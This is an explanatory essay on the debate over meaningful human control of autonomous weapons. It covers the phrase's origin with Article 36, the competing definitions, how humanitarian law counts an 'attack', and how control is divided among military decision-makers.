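# Meaningful human control over weapon systems: acts of force, operator awareness and the ability to intervene

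## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Many states and organisations believe that people must keep a certain degree and kind of control over the use of force when weapons can select and strike targets on their own. The British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for this in 2013. Since 2014 diplomats have debated it mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members restrict particular kinds of arms and decide by consensus. They have not agreed on what it means. Some want a person to follow every attack and be able to call it off, while others would accept a trained commander who understands the weapon and the place where it will be used before launching it.

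An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human input once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) noted after a meeting of 21 states and 13 independent experts that there was no internationally agreed definition. UN guidance now describes such weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

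### Two existing weapons and "the loop"

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. The crew has only seconds to respond to a missile close to the ship, so they set the firing conditions in advance and switch the gun to automatic. It then detects, tracks and shoots at whatever meets those conditions, without anyone pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems like this on ships, vehicles or bases. Militaries had used them for decades without much argument about their legality.

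The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects the signals of an air-defence radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. It raises harder questions about human control because whoever launches it chooses the area and the type of target but cannot know which radar it will hit, or whether any radar there will be transmitting. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, named it as one of two deployed weapons that move and strike without human approval of the specific target. Few countries had chosen to field anything like it.

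Specialists often describe such differences by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to strike it and striking. A person in the loop must approve each strike, as the crew of a remotely piloted Reaper drone does. A person on the loop watches the weapon and can override it, as sailors do with a Phalanx. When people are out of the loop, as with the original, fire-and-forget Harpy, nobody can guide or override the weapon after launch. These terms don't describe how well the person understands the situation, which the newer phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to cover.

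### The rules commanders already have to follow

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all these weapons. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. These rules concern attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary in offence or defence. One attack may include several strikes.

Distinction means that the parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Whether an object is a military objective depends on what it contributes to military action at the time. A bridge that a tank column uses in the morning may no longer be a military objective by evening.

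Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about which harms and advantages count.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do what they can to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

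### How a reply to the British government produced the phrase

Article 36 is named after the provision of the same protocol that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2012 the group's staff called for a ban on autonomous armed robots, in a text that the ICRC later reprinted in its legal casebook. They used the example of landmines to argue that when the mere presence of a victim sets off a weapon, its user can rarely ensure that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

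On 23 April 2013, Article 36 issued a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), to accompany the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a new policy paper. The policy paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), criticised the British government's position. A minister, Lord Astor, had just promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports a target to its supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry considered such an attack entirely legal, provided that the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

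Both statements could be true if "human control" meant little enough. Article 36 observed that a human would set at least some of the mission parameters for any fully autonomous weapon anyone envisaged, so a promise of human control in that sense excluded nothing. Two months later another minister repeated Lord Astor's promise in the House of Commons and added, as Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records, that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive system runs in automatic mode. Article 36's remedy was to ask for *meaningful* human control *over individual attacks*.

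People were discussing human control before Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, supplied the phrase "meaningful human control". UNIDIR traced the discussion to a 2010 statement by experts in Berlin, who warned of the loss of human control, and to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, which also required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Heather Roff, a researcher who worked with Moyes on the idea from 2014, recalls in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024) that he privately called it a "political concept", a means of getting states to negotiate a ban.

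In a background paper for the CCW, Article 36 (2016), Moyes openly described "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a debate, not its conclusion. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it was general, did not tie control to a particular context or outcome, and suggested human meaning, while the alternatives sounded administrative.

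Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that the need to keep meaningful human control over targeting emerged as governments' main common ground when they first met on autonomous weapons under the CCW, in May 2014. UNIDIR describes slightly more reserved support, with many states welcoming the concept and others wanting more work on it first. Campaigners soon made the concept part of their definition of the weapons they opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The scope of a ban drafted that way would depend on how "meaningful" was interpreted.

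### The person with the light bulb

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, gives the clearest statement of what the phrase excludes. They based the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer signals, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

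Hardly anybody disputes the premise about machines with no human control. Three years earlier, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the group Article 36 had already judged that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roamed at will and killed without reporting back. The premise about the button matters more, because it applies to arrangements in which a human takes part every time.

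Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person sitting in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. They credit the example to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and Article 36 had used a similar one. The person fires every shot and so is in the loop in the strictest sense. But the person doesn't know what the light indicates, what the weapon will hit or who is standing nearby, and so never has a reason not to press the button. If the bulb were wired directly to the trigger, the weapon would fire the same shots.

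A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also acts on a signal from a machine. Sensors and computers supply everything on the display, the decision may take seconds, and a computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless count this as meaningful control, since the pilot combines the display with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the overall situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. The two people make the same hand movement but differ in what they know and whether they use it. This makes the premise easy to accept but hard to write into a rule, because it is much harder for an inspector to check whether the person at the button understood anything than to check that the weapon has a button.

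### Three early definitions

By the spring of 2015, three groups had written conditions for meaningful human control. Article 36 listed its conditions in the 2013 paper. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots, read out its own list at the May 2014 meeting (ICRAC 2014). Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote theirs for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, after reviewing the other two.

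| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | "Adequate contextual information" on the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects | "Full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, with the ability to perceive and react to changes since planning | Enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful |
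| What the person does | Starts the attack by a positive action | Takes an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate on the target, the need to attack it and the likely incidental harm | Makes an informed, conscious decision about using the weapon |
| Power to stop the attack | No condition | A means of rapid suspension or abortion | No condition |
| Weapon and training | No condition | No condition | A weapon designed and tested, and an operator trained, for effective control |
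| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome | No condition | Follows if the person decides knowingly and with enough information |

All three rule out the person with the light bulb, but they disagree on almost everything else, as the two weapons described earlier show. Phalanx causes little disagreement. Even ICRAC thought that such guns may be acceptable for defence against military objects, because they stand on a fixed base in uncluttered surroundings and someone watches them constantly, ready to shut them down.

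Whether the Harpy is under meaningful human control depends on which list is applied. It fails ICRAC's list if nobody can recall it. It could pass Horowitz and Scharre's, because they expressly accept fire-and-forget weapons used by trained operators who know the weapon's limits and how it behaves in a given environment. It is unclear whether it passes Article 36's, because a commander can explain why radars in general are targets but has no information about a particular radar that the munition has yet to find.

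The lists differ partly because they have different starting points. ICRAC started with the weaknesses of machines, which it believed could not distinguish, weigh or adapt as the law requires, and it wanted a human who could make up for each weakness. Horowitz and Scharre started with weapons that armed forces already use without controversy and looked for what the human role in them had in common. They found ICRAC's conditions on awareness and on aborting an attack so idealised that even the catapult and the thrown rock would fail them. The drawback of their own approach is that a definition designed to fit existing practice will rarely give grounds for criticising it, and any poor practice becomes part of the standard.

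By 2016 Moyes had expanded Article 36's list to include predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which resembles Horowitz and Scharre's condition on design and testing, and "a potential for timely intervention", a weaker form of ICRAC's abort mechanism. Roff and Moyes even allowed that another system or process might intervene in place of a human. Roff has since insisted that the concept was always about processes and rules that people create and never about physical control of a weapon in flight. That fairly describes her work with Moyes, but not what ICRAC asked for.

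### What the control is for

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow once the purposes of human control are clear. Horowitz and Scharre found three in the writings of the concept's supporters: accountability, moral responsibility and controllability.

Accountability means that someone answers for a wrongful strike. Suppose a weapon normally works within the law, then malfunctions and hits the wrong target. People developed, tested and deployed it, but no one chose that target, so perhaps no one is to blame. Supporters call this the accountability gap. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real case from 2003, early in the Iraq war, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. The law ties blame to control. Roff and Moyes explain that a court can hold a commander responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if the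 commander had "effective control" over those subordinates.

Moral responsibility concerns who makes the judgement. In its 2013 paper, Article 36 objected to the Ministry of Defence's remark that proportionality would be difficult "for a machine to solve", because the remark treated proportionality as a problem with a solution. The group argued that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral choice, and that the law's authority comes from people who could break it but choose to comply. This argument would hold however much the technology improved, whereas one based on the unreliability of machines might not.

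Controllability is the most practical of the three. Armed forces rarely want weapons they cannot control, but some accept more risk than others, especially when they fear falling behind a rival. A faulty autonomous weapon could also strike many wrong targets, whereas a faulty shell would do its damage once.

An arrangement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A government could make an officer answerable for every strike by a weapon that the officer had no means of influencing. That would close the accountability gap on paper, but nobody would make the moral judgement. An extensively tested missile defence system may be highly controllable even though no human weighs individual shots. ICRAC's insistence on deliberation fits moral responsibility best, whereas the testing and training in Horowitz and Scharre's list mainly serve controllability. A list written for one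 purpose will therefore be too lax or needlessly strict for anyone who cares chiefly about another.

### A new legal duty, or a way of meeting old ones

Horowitz and Scharre found two views on whether meaningful human control adds anything to the law. Some writers see it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps commanders comply with existing rules, which are the same whether a soldier kills directly or deploys a machine that picks the target. Others, whom Horowitz and Scharre call maximalists, consider the existing rules necessary but insufficient. They would outlaw a weapon that lacked meaningful human control even if its users could satisfy distinction, proportionality and every other current rule. Some of them hold that the law always implied a duty to keep such control, and that nobody needed to spell it out while humans carried out all acts of force directly.

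Article 36 holds parts of both views. In 2013 it conceded that existing rules do not explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons or explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack. In 2014 it wrote in *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* that the law already implies an expectation of human control, and in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* it called for a new treaty to make the obligation explicit.

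Moyes connected these positions in a 2016 paper. The law addresses humans, and machines do not apply legal rules. A munition that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process, and its commander has to anticipate the results. The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge the military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law therefore presupposes a human judgement about each attack, but it does not fix how large an attack may be. Moyes feared that states with autonomous weapons would interpret "attack" so broadly that one judgement would cover a great deal of violence. An explicit rule was meant to prevent this.

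In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the law contains no duty of meaningful human control. It requires every weapon to comply with existing obligations, and she sees little to suggest that meaningful human control is an additional obligation for an autonomous weapon that passes its legal review.

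Trabucco also criticises each part of Article 36's original definition, arguing that commanders must already gather information about an attack, that requiring a human to authorise each engagement gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the weapon behaves. The point about information is correct, but it also means that armed forces could not call this part of the definition unreasonable. The loss of speed is a real disadvantage, but whether to accept it is what is in dispute. The objection to accountability is the weakest, because people who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to prepare it more carefully. Roff and Moyes had included accountability partly for that effect.

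The same dispute divided the CCW's members in November 2026, when they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The members instead gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. Moyes's phrase is still in use. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during that conference, urges states in its full title to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

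## Control over a single act of force

In 2013, Article 36 called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", rather than over the weapon, the mission or the war. This made legal sense because most of the targeting rules in Additional Protocol I apply to attacks. But if people must judge every attack, how often they must do so depends on how much violence counts as one attack, which the protocol leaves largely open.

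### What Articles 49 and 57 require

Article 49 of the protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, whether in offence or defence. A rifle shot and a bombing raid both fit this definition, as does shooting down an incoming missile to defend a ship. *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, calls the definition "seemingly broad" and warns lawyers not to end their inquiry there.

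Article 57 places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and refrain from attacking if they expect excessive harm. The article also requires attackers to warn civilians where circumstances permit and, where several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Attackers must also call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but the article doesn't specify who must do this.

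Autonomy complicates most of these duties. Someone who launches a weapon that searches for tanks doesn't choose which tank it hits and probably won't know when or where it will strike. That person has to verify a target that nobody has found yet and estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing where they will be.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon's design does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, but the attacker could feasibly use a slower one that allows intervention, the rules on precautions may require the slower weapon. The ICRC applies the same reasoning when using an autonomous weapon would make it impossible to warn civilians.

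### The argument for judging attack by attack

Roff and Moyes based their 2016 argument on the wording of Article 57. They inferred that its drafters expected people to use their own judgement and take precautions for each attack, because the article addresses those who plan or decide on attacks.

Such a judgement requires information about a particular place and time. A commander has to know what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon behaves and what surrounds the target, and then weigh the likely result against the risks. The commander's predictions become less accurate as the weapon gets less reliable, the surroundings more complicated, the area wider and the operation longer.

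Roff and Moyes therefore placed the duty at the lowest level at which someone must apply the law. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level of individual engagements from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the whole war. A general who orders the destruction of all enemy armour in a province is making an operational decision. The general has not made a judgement about a particular tank beside a particular road, so the order cannot replace the judgement that Article 57 requires.

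They concluded from this that an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the reasons given for it, which support a separate judgement about each attack but not always a separate order. A commander who knows enough about two bridges can judge both attacks in advance and order a pilot to bomb one bridge after the other. Nobody would demand a second order between them unless something had changed. A separate order is necessary when the commander could not have judged the second attack at the time of the first, which will often be the case if the weapon has to find the second target itself.

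Roff's later account fits this milder reading. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in 2024, she explained that Moyes chose the attack as the level of analysis to confine autonomous weapons in time and space, so that their users could anticipate the effects. An electronic boundary or limits on the weapons' size and power could confine them in this way. She rejected the idea that a human must pull a trigger for every shot. She added that the level of analysis matters less when lawyers review a new weapon, since a weapon that can be used lawfully may pass at any level.

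### The fear that "attack" will stretch

Roff shared Moyes's fear that states would broaden the meaning of "attack" once weapons could search large areas for long periods. An armed force could describe everything a weapon did between launch and return as a single attack. One approval would then technically satisfy Article 57 for dozens of strikes in places the commander knew little about. If states broadened the term further, a decision about a whole campaign might count as a decision about an attack.

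This is why they wanted an explicit requirement of human control, not just a promise to comply with the law. A government could keep that promise by redefining "attack".

Their argument risks being circular, because they define the necessary control by reference to attacks and then use it to limit what counts as an attack. To avoid this, they treat an attack as too broad once the commander no longer knows enough about the area and the period to predict what the weapon will do. That is a sensible test, but predictability is a matter of degree, so the test doesn't set a clear boundary.

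An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and they acknowledged that it was still an open question how close together the objects must be and how long the attack may last.

Additional Protocol I contains one partial limit. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a city, town or village as a single objective. For instance, an attacker may not treat two barracks at opposite ends of a town as one target and shell everything in between. The rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, and it doesn't set a maximum area, duration or number of targets. States generally seem to agree that they would have to limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates to avoid indiscriminate attacks, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Compliance with IHL in the Development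 and Use of AWS* (2023). They have not agreed on when a user could no longer foresee the effects.

### Thirteen attacks, or eight, or two

The legal researcher Jonathan Kwik (2024) argues in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* that the limits on autonomous weapons depend heavily on how "attack" is defined, and that definition is missing. The duty to judge each attack would rule out autonomous weapons altogether if every shot were an attack, but would permit a great deal of autonomous activity if every activation were one. He considers both readings inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting.

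The Asser Institute (2024), the research centre in The Hague where Kwik works, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical commander. At noon the commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The commander has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does.

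Kwik's own method gives five attacks. It groups strikes that are close together in time and space, and how close they must be depends on the context. The institute leaves readers to work out the total, but the platoon's four tanks probably form one attack because they were together, while the tanks on the city's routes were far enough apart to count separately.

The number of attacks that a launch counts as determines how often the commander must verify targets and consider calling the weapon off, and it also affects proportionality. For example, a weapon might destroy ten tanks, nine in empty fields and the tenth beside a clinic, where the explosion kills 15 civilians. A lawyer who considers the tenth strike alone may well find 15 deaths excessive for one tank, while one who treats the whole launch as a single attack would compare those deaths with ten tanks and might accept the strike.

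Several governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, hold that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only within limits. If a force launches loitering munitions against several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, a commander may consider how each strike contributes to the assault. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the commander must assess the advantage of each one separately. The ICRC also insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Its position would stop an armed force from grouping the ten tanks merely because one launch destroyed them all, although the force could still claim that they belonged to a common plan.

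### Two launches compared

A single launch can lead to several attacks over a large area and many hours. For example, a commander can send out a group of loitering munitions that recognise tanks and dive into them. The commander can set them to search a small area briefly or a large one for half a day.

| | Short launch | Long launch |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the search area | 5 km | 50 km |
| Search area | About 79 square kilometres | About 7,850 square kilometres |
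| Duration | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Area multiplied by hours | About 39 | About 94,000 |
| Human acts needed to start it | One | One |

The long launch has ten times the radius of the short one, so it covers 100 times the area, and it lasts 24 times as long. Its area multiplied by its duration is therefore 2,400 times greater, yet the commander begins each launch with the same single act.

This product gives a rough idea of how much the commander has to foresee, although no court uses it as a measure. Some anti-tank weapons detect targets by particular sounds or vibrations and may mistake farm or construction machinery for a tank. Suppose that one such machine appears, on average, in every 1,000 square kilometres each hour. The commander could then expect 0.04 of them during the short launch, or about one in every 25 launches, and about 94 during the long launch. If there were enough munitions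 and they found every machine, the same fault would endanger civilians occasionally in short launches and almost certainly in a long one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of machines. A long search over an empty stretch of sea could be safer than a short one over a town during the morning rush. A larger search area contains more of whatever is there, and a commander is less likely to know what that is. A drone could film 79 square kilometres shortly before a launch, and most of the footage might still be accurate half an hour later. Over 7,850 square kilometres and 12 hours, people will go to work, convoys will move and the front line may shift.

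If one launch is one attack, both commanders have met the demand for human judgement about each attack. Roff and Moyes would object to the longer launch because its commander cannot know enough about such a large area over such a long period. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit area and duration directly, partly for the same reason.

### One launch, many attacks

The ICRC has proposed a way to keep the meaning of "attack" from expanding. It treats each time a weapon selects and strikes a specific person or object as a separate attack, however many shots it takes. But it holds that all these attacks begin when a human activates the weapon, because that is the last time anyone can make the required judgements if nobody intervenes afterwards. The ICRC draws on a 1996 agreement on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone steps on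 it.

On this view, a commander whose munitions destroy 12 tanks has launched 12 attacks with one act. Before acting, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Commanders therefore have much less to gain from calling a large operation a single attack, because extending its duration or area adds to the possible strikes they must consider beforehand.

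However, this way of counting conflicts with Roff and Moyes's rule that a weapon may not go from one attack to another without a human order. Under the ICRC's definition, any weapon that strikes two objects by itself carries out two attacks, so a Phalanx in automatic mode would break the rule by shooting down a second missile, even if the crew were watching. Roff and Moyes avoid this result by allowing an attack to include several targets, but they feared states would abuse that flexibility. The ICRC avoids it by asking for foresight and effective supervision instead of a new order for each attack.

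A government that defines an attack narrowly therefore cannot require an order for every attack unless it gives up defensive guns that most navies regard as uncontroversial. If it defines an attack broadly, it can require an order every time, but the requirement may exclude very little.

### Whose decision it is

Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, found that armed forces usually divide the decision to use force among many people rather than leaving it to a single commander. In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, Ekelhof described a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to satellite coordinates.

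Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates and the points to aim at, along with an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended bombs and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked and approved the target. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests the best moment to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the release switch. The bombs then guide themselves to the compound.

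The pilot will probably never see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the strike is lawful. Because the staff have judged the risk to civilians to be low, the pilot may not need permission before releasing the bombs.

If we consider only the pilot's own role, this pilot resembles the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Ekelhof sees arguments both ways, since the pilot does at least expect a particular effect on a known target, but thinks we should instead ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. People at several stages set the objectives, approve the target, estimate the harm and choose the weapon, and they may approve the target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof calls this distributed control and argues that a rule focused on the operator and the trigger would be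 based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces work.

Targets that appear unexpectedly leave less time to prepare. A pilot already in the air may receive only the information needed to strike, and may not know what type of target it is. Ekelhof notes that the pilot's part in complying with the law can be very different in such missions, but control is still spread across several people.

Roff and Moyes said that orders from the operational level cannot show control over attacks. This makes more sense as a rule about what a person has judged than as a rule about their place in the chain of command. In Ekelhof's example of an F-16 mission, the staff who examine the target work at the operational level, so under the second reading even an ordinary air strike with a pilot on board would fail the rule. Although the staff worked in a headquarters, they judged a specific attack on one compound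 at known coordinates, which the mission plan matched with particular bombs.

People who divide control in this way can still control the act, provided that between them they have made every judgement the law requires about the target and that news of any important change reaches someone who can act on it. The F-16 mission meets the first condition. It meets the second only if someone other than the pilot would notice a change and send a message in time. If buses full of civilians arrived at the compound after take-off, for example, the pilot could not see them through the cloud. Article 57 doesn't say who must cancel an attack, so the armed force has to give someone that job.

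The law allows this division of labour. SIPRI found common ground among states and experts that the duty to take precautions may rest with several people, because planning and deciding on an attack are normally shared tasks. But each person may then assume that somebody else has checked. For example, a lawyer may rely on the intelligence report and the pilot on the lawyer's approval, so nobody questions an error in the report before the pilot releases the bomb.

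Involving more people does not ensure that anyone considers the specific target an autonomous weapon hits. For the 12-hour launch described earlier, engineers could test the recognition software, planners could choose the area, lawyers could approve tanks as a type of target and an officer could give the order. Even if all of them did careful work, none would have considered the particular vehicle that the munition eventually hits. The staff behind the F-16 strike, by contrast, had considered the specific compound. Ekelhof's account is a good reason to look beyond the person at the trigger, but it doesn't show that approving a category of targets amounts to controlling a strike on one of them.

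### The decision to deploy

Nathan Wood, a military ethics researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks approving the use of a weapon can be enough. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that the law regulates how people use weapons and imposes no duties on the weapons themselves. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence, and acts require someone who acts. A weapon cannot choose, so in Wood's view it cannot attack. Once a person has deployed it, it only carries out a process, much as a shell follows the path its gun crew set. Wood finds a similar view in Gaeta's (2023) *Who acts when autonomous weapons strike?*, which examines whether a strike can count as the weapon's own act for the purposes of legal responsibility.

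The law therefore judges a person's decision to use a certain weapon in a certain place, knowing the weapon's faults. Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there alongside the military staff, and an office building stands next door. For the sake of argument, Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and between three and five civilians.

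Critics could object that the drone violates distinction because it aims at civilians, whereas the bomb kills them only incidentally. Wood replies by asking who committed the violation, and when. The attacker intends to put the command centre out of action with either weapon, and the drone has no intentions. If being unable to tell civilians from soldiers made a weapon unlawful, the bomb would fail more badly, since it cannot tell them apart at all. Because Article 57 requires the attacker to minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the attacker would normally have to use the drone.

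The comparison is a strong argument against any rule that would prefer a more destructive weapon merely because a person aimed it. It is also consistent with the ICRC's view that human judgement has to come before activation if nobody will guide the weapon afterwards.

Wood and the ICRC disagree about what a commander may accept at that moment. The ICRC considers launching a weapon against military vehicles an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Wood argues that such a launch may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminate weapon is available and the expected harm is not excessive. Wood treats the mistaken strikes as incidental harm, which the law permits within limits, while the ICRC treats them as strikes on civilian objects and holds that each strike must satisfy the rule of distinction.

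The ICRC and Wood disagree in a similar way about soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The law forbids attacks on them, and the ICRC doubts that a weapon could recognise them reliably, because its sensors may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one preparing to fire. Wood answers that surrendering soldiers must make their intention clear and that machines can recognise gestures such as raised hands. In the case of the wounded, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench may have to notice that an enemy is helpless, while a pilot flying fast overhead may be unable to. Wood would hold the user of an autonomous weapon to a standard that takes account of the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. Under that standard, a weapon with poor sensors would have fewer lawful uses but would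 not be unlawful in general.

Whether the drone's mistakes are incidental depends on how one describes the attack. If the objective is the command centre, the death of the cleaner with the mop is incidental to an attack on a military building. If each person the drone shoots is an objective, the attacker had a duty to do everything feasible to verify that none was a civilian, and knew beforehand that the drone would misidentify some of them. Wood can plausibly choose the first description because the drone stays inside one building, which a person has identified and judged to be military.

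The commander of the 12-hour launch has no such building to identify and could say only that the objective was any tank within 50 kilometres, which describes a type of target and not a specific one. Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large areas, and that less predictable weapons should have fewer permitted uses. The argument shows that a decision to deploy can include the judgement the law requires when the attack is small and its object is known. It does not establish how large the attack can become before the person who launches it is no longer judging any particular strike.

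## Control over the wider course of a conflict

People can judge every attack carefully and still lose control of the war. Each strike may be lawful and well aimed while the fighting spreads to places nobody meant to attack, or continues after it no longer serves a purpose. Controlling a conflict means deciding what the fighting is for, who may use force and against what, how far the fighting may spread or intensify, and when to pause or end it. These decisions are broader than those needed to control a single act of force, which concern whether to strike a particular target at a given time with a given weapon.

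No government has complete control over the course of a conflict, because its enemy makes decisions too. A president can order a ceasefire, but the other side may keep shooting. The most anyone can reasonably ask is that people choose each side's aims and limits, and that its forces change course in time when those people change their minds.

### UNIDIR's map of 24 decisions

Merel Ekelhof, who described the F-16 mission, later worked at UNIDIR on a framework of the decisions people make before a strike. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) shows the framework as an iceberg. The strike is the tip, and the decisions behind it are under water, with the political ones at the bottom. The full diagram, which UNIDIR also published in Spanish as *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), lists 24 decisions, tasks and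 actions.

| Level | Number | What people decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 2 | Decide that military intervention is necessary; set its political aims and any mandate |
| Strategic | 4 | Set the campaign's objectives and desired end state, a civilian casualty threshold, the types of target that forces may attack, and the rules of engagement |
| Operational | 7 | Turn strategy into objectives for the forces; analyse, validate, nominate and rank targets; match weapons to them and estimate civilian harm; approve them, with or without limits |
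| Tactical planning | 5 | Study the target's details and the weapon's effects; plan for mishaps such as lost communications; check the equipment; brief the crew |
| Tactical execution | 6 | Search for the target, locate and identify it, track it, make final checks, strike or call off the strike, assess the result |

Thirteen of the 24 come before mission planning starts at the tactical level, and some of them govern hundreds of strikes at once. Rules of engagement set out when, how and to what degree the military may use force. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. The casualty threshold is the number of civilian casualties that political leaders will accept from an operation before commanders must ask a higher level for special permission. UNIDIR warns against confusing it with proportionality. The threshold determines who has to approve a strike, and a strike below it may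 still be unlawful.

The law also differs from one level to another. Leaders who decide to intervene must respect the UN Charter, which forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. From the strategic level downwards, humanitarian law applies as well.

This map covers planned targeting, so it leaves out self-defence and direct contact between opposing forces, which is how an unintended clash would probably begin. People can cancel an attack at the tactical level, and strategists define a desired end state in advance, but none of the 24 steps is a decision to pause or end the campaign.

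### Before, during and after

Roff and Moyes divided human control by time instead of by rank. Before a war, it depends on the people who design, buy and test weapons and train soldiers to use them. A weapon is predictable only in circumstances that its makers and users understand, so it has to come with guidance on where it may be used. Biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared the results, but Roff and Moyes doubted that weapons designers would show similar restraint unless outsiders demanded it. In 2016 there was no agreement on what form of control designers should build in.

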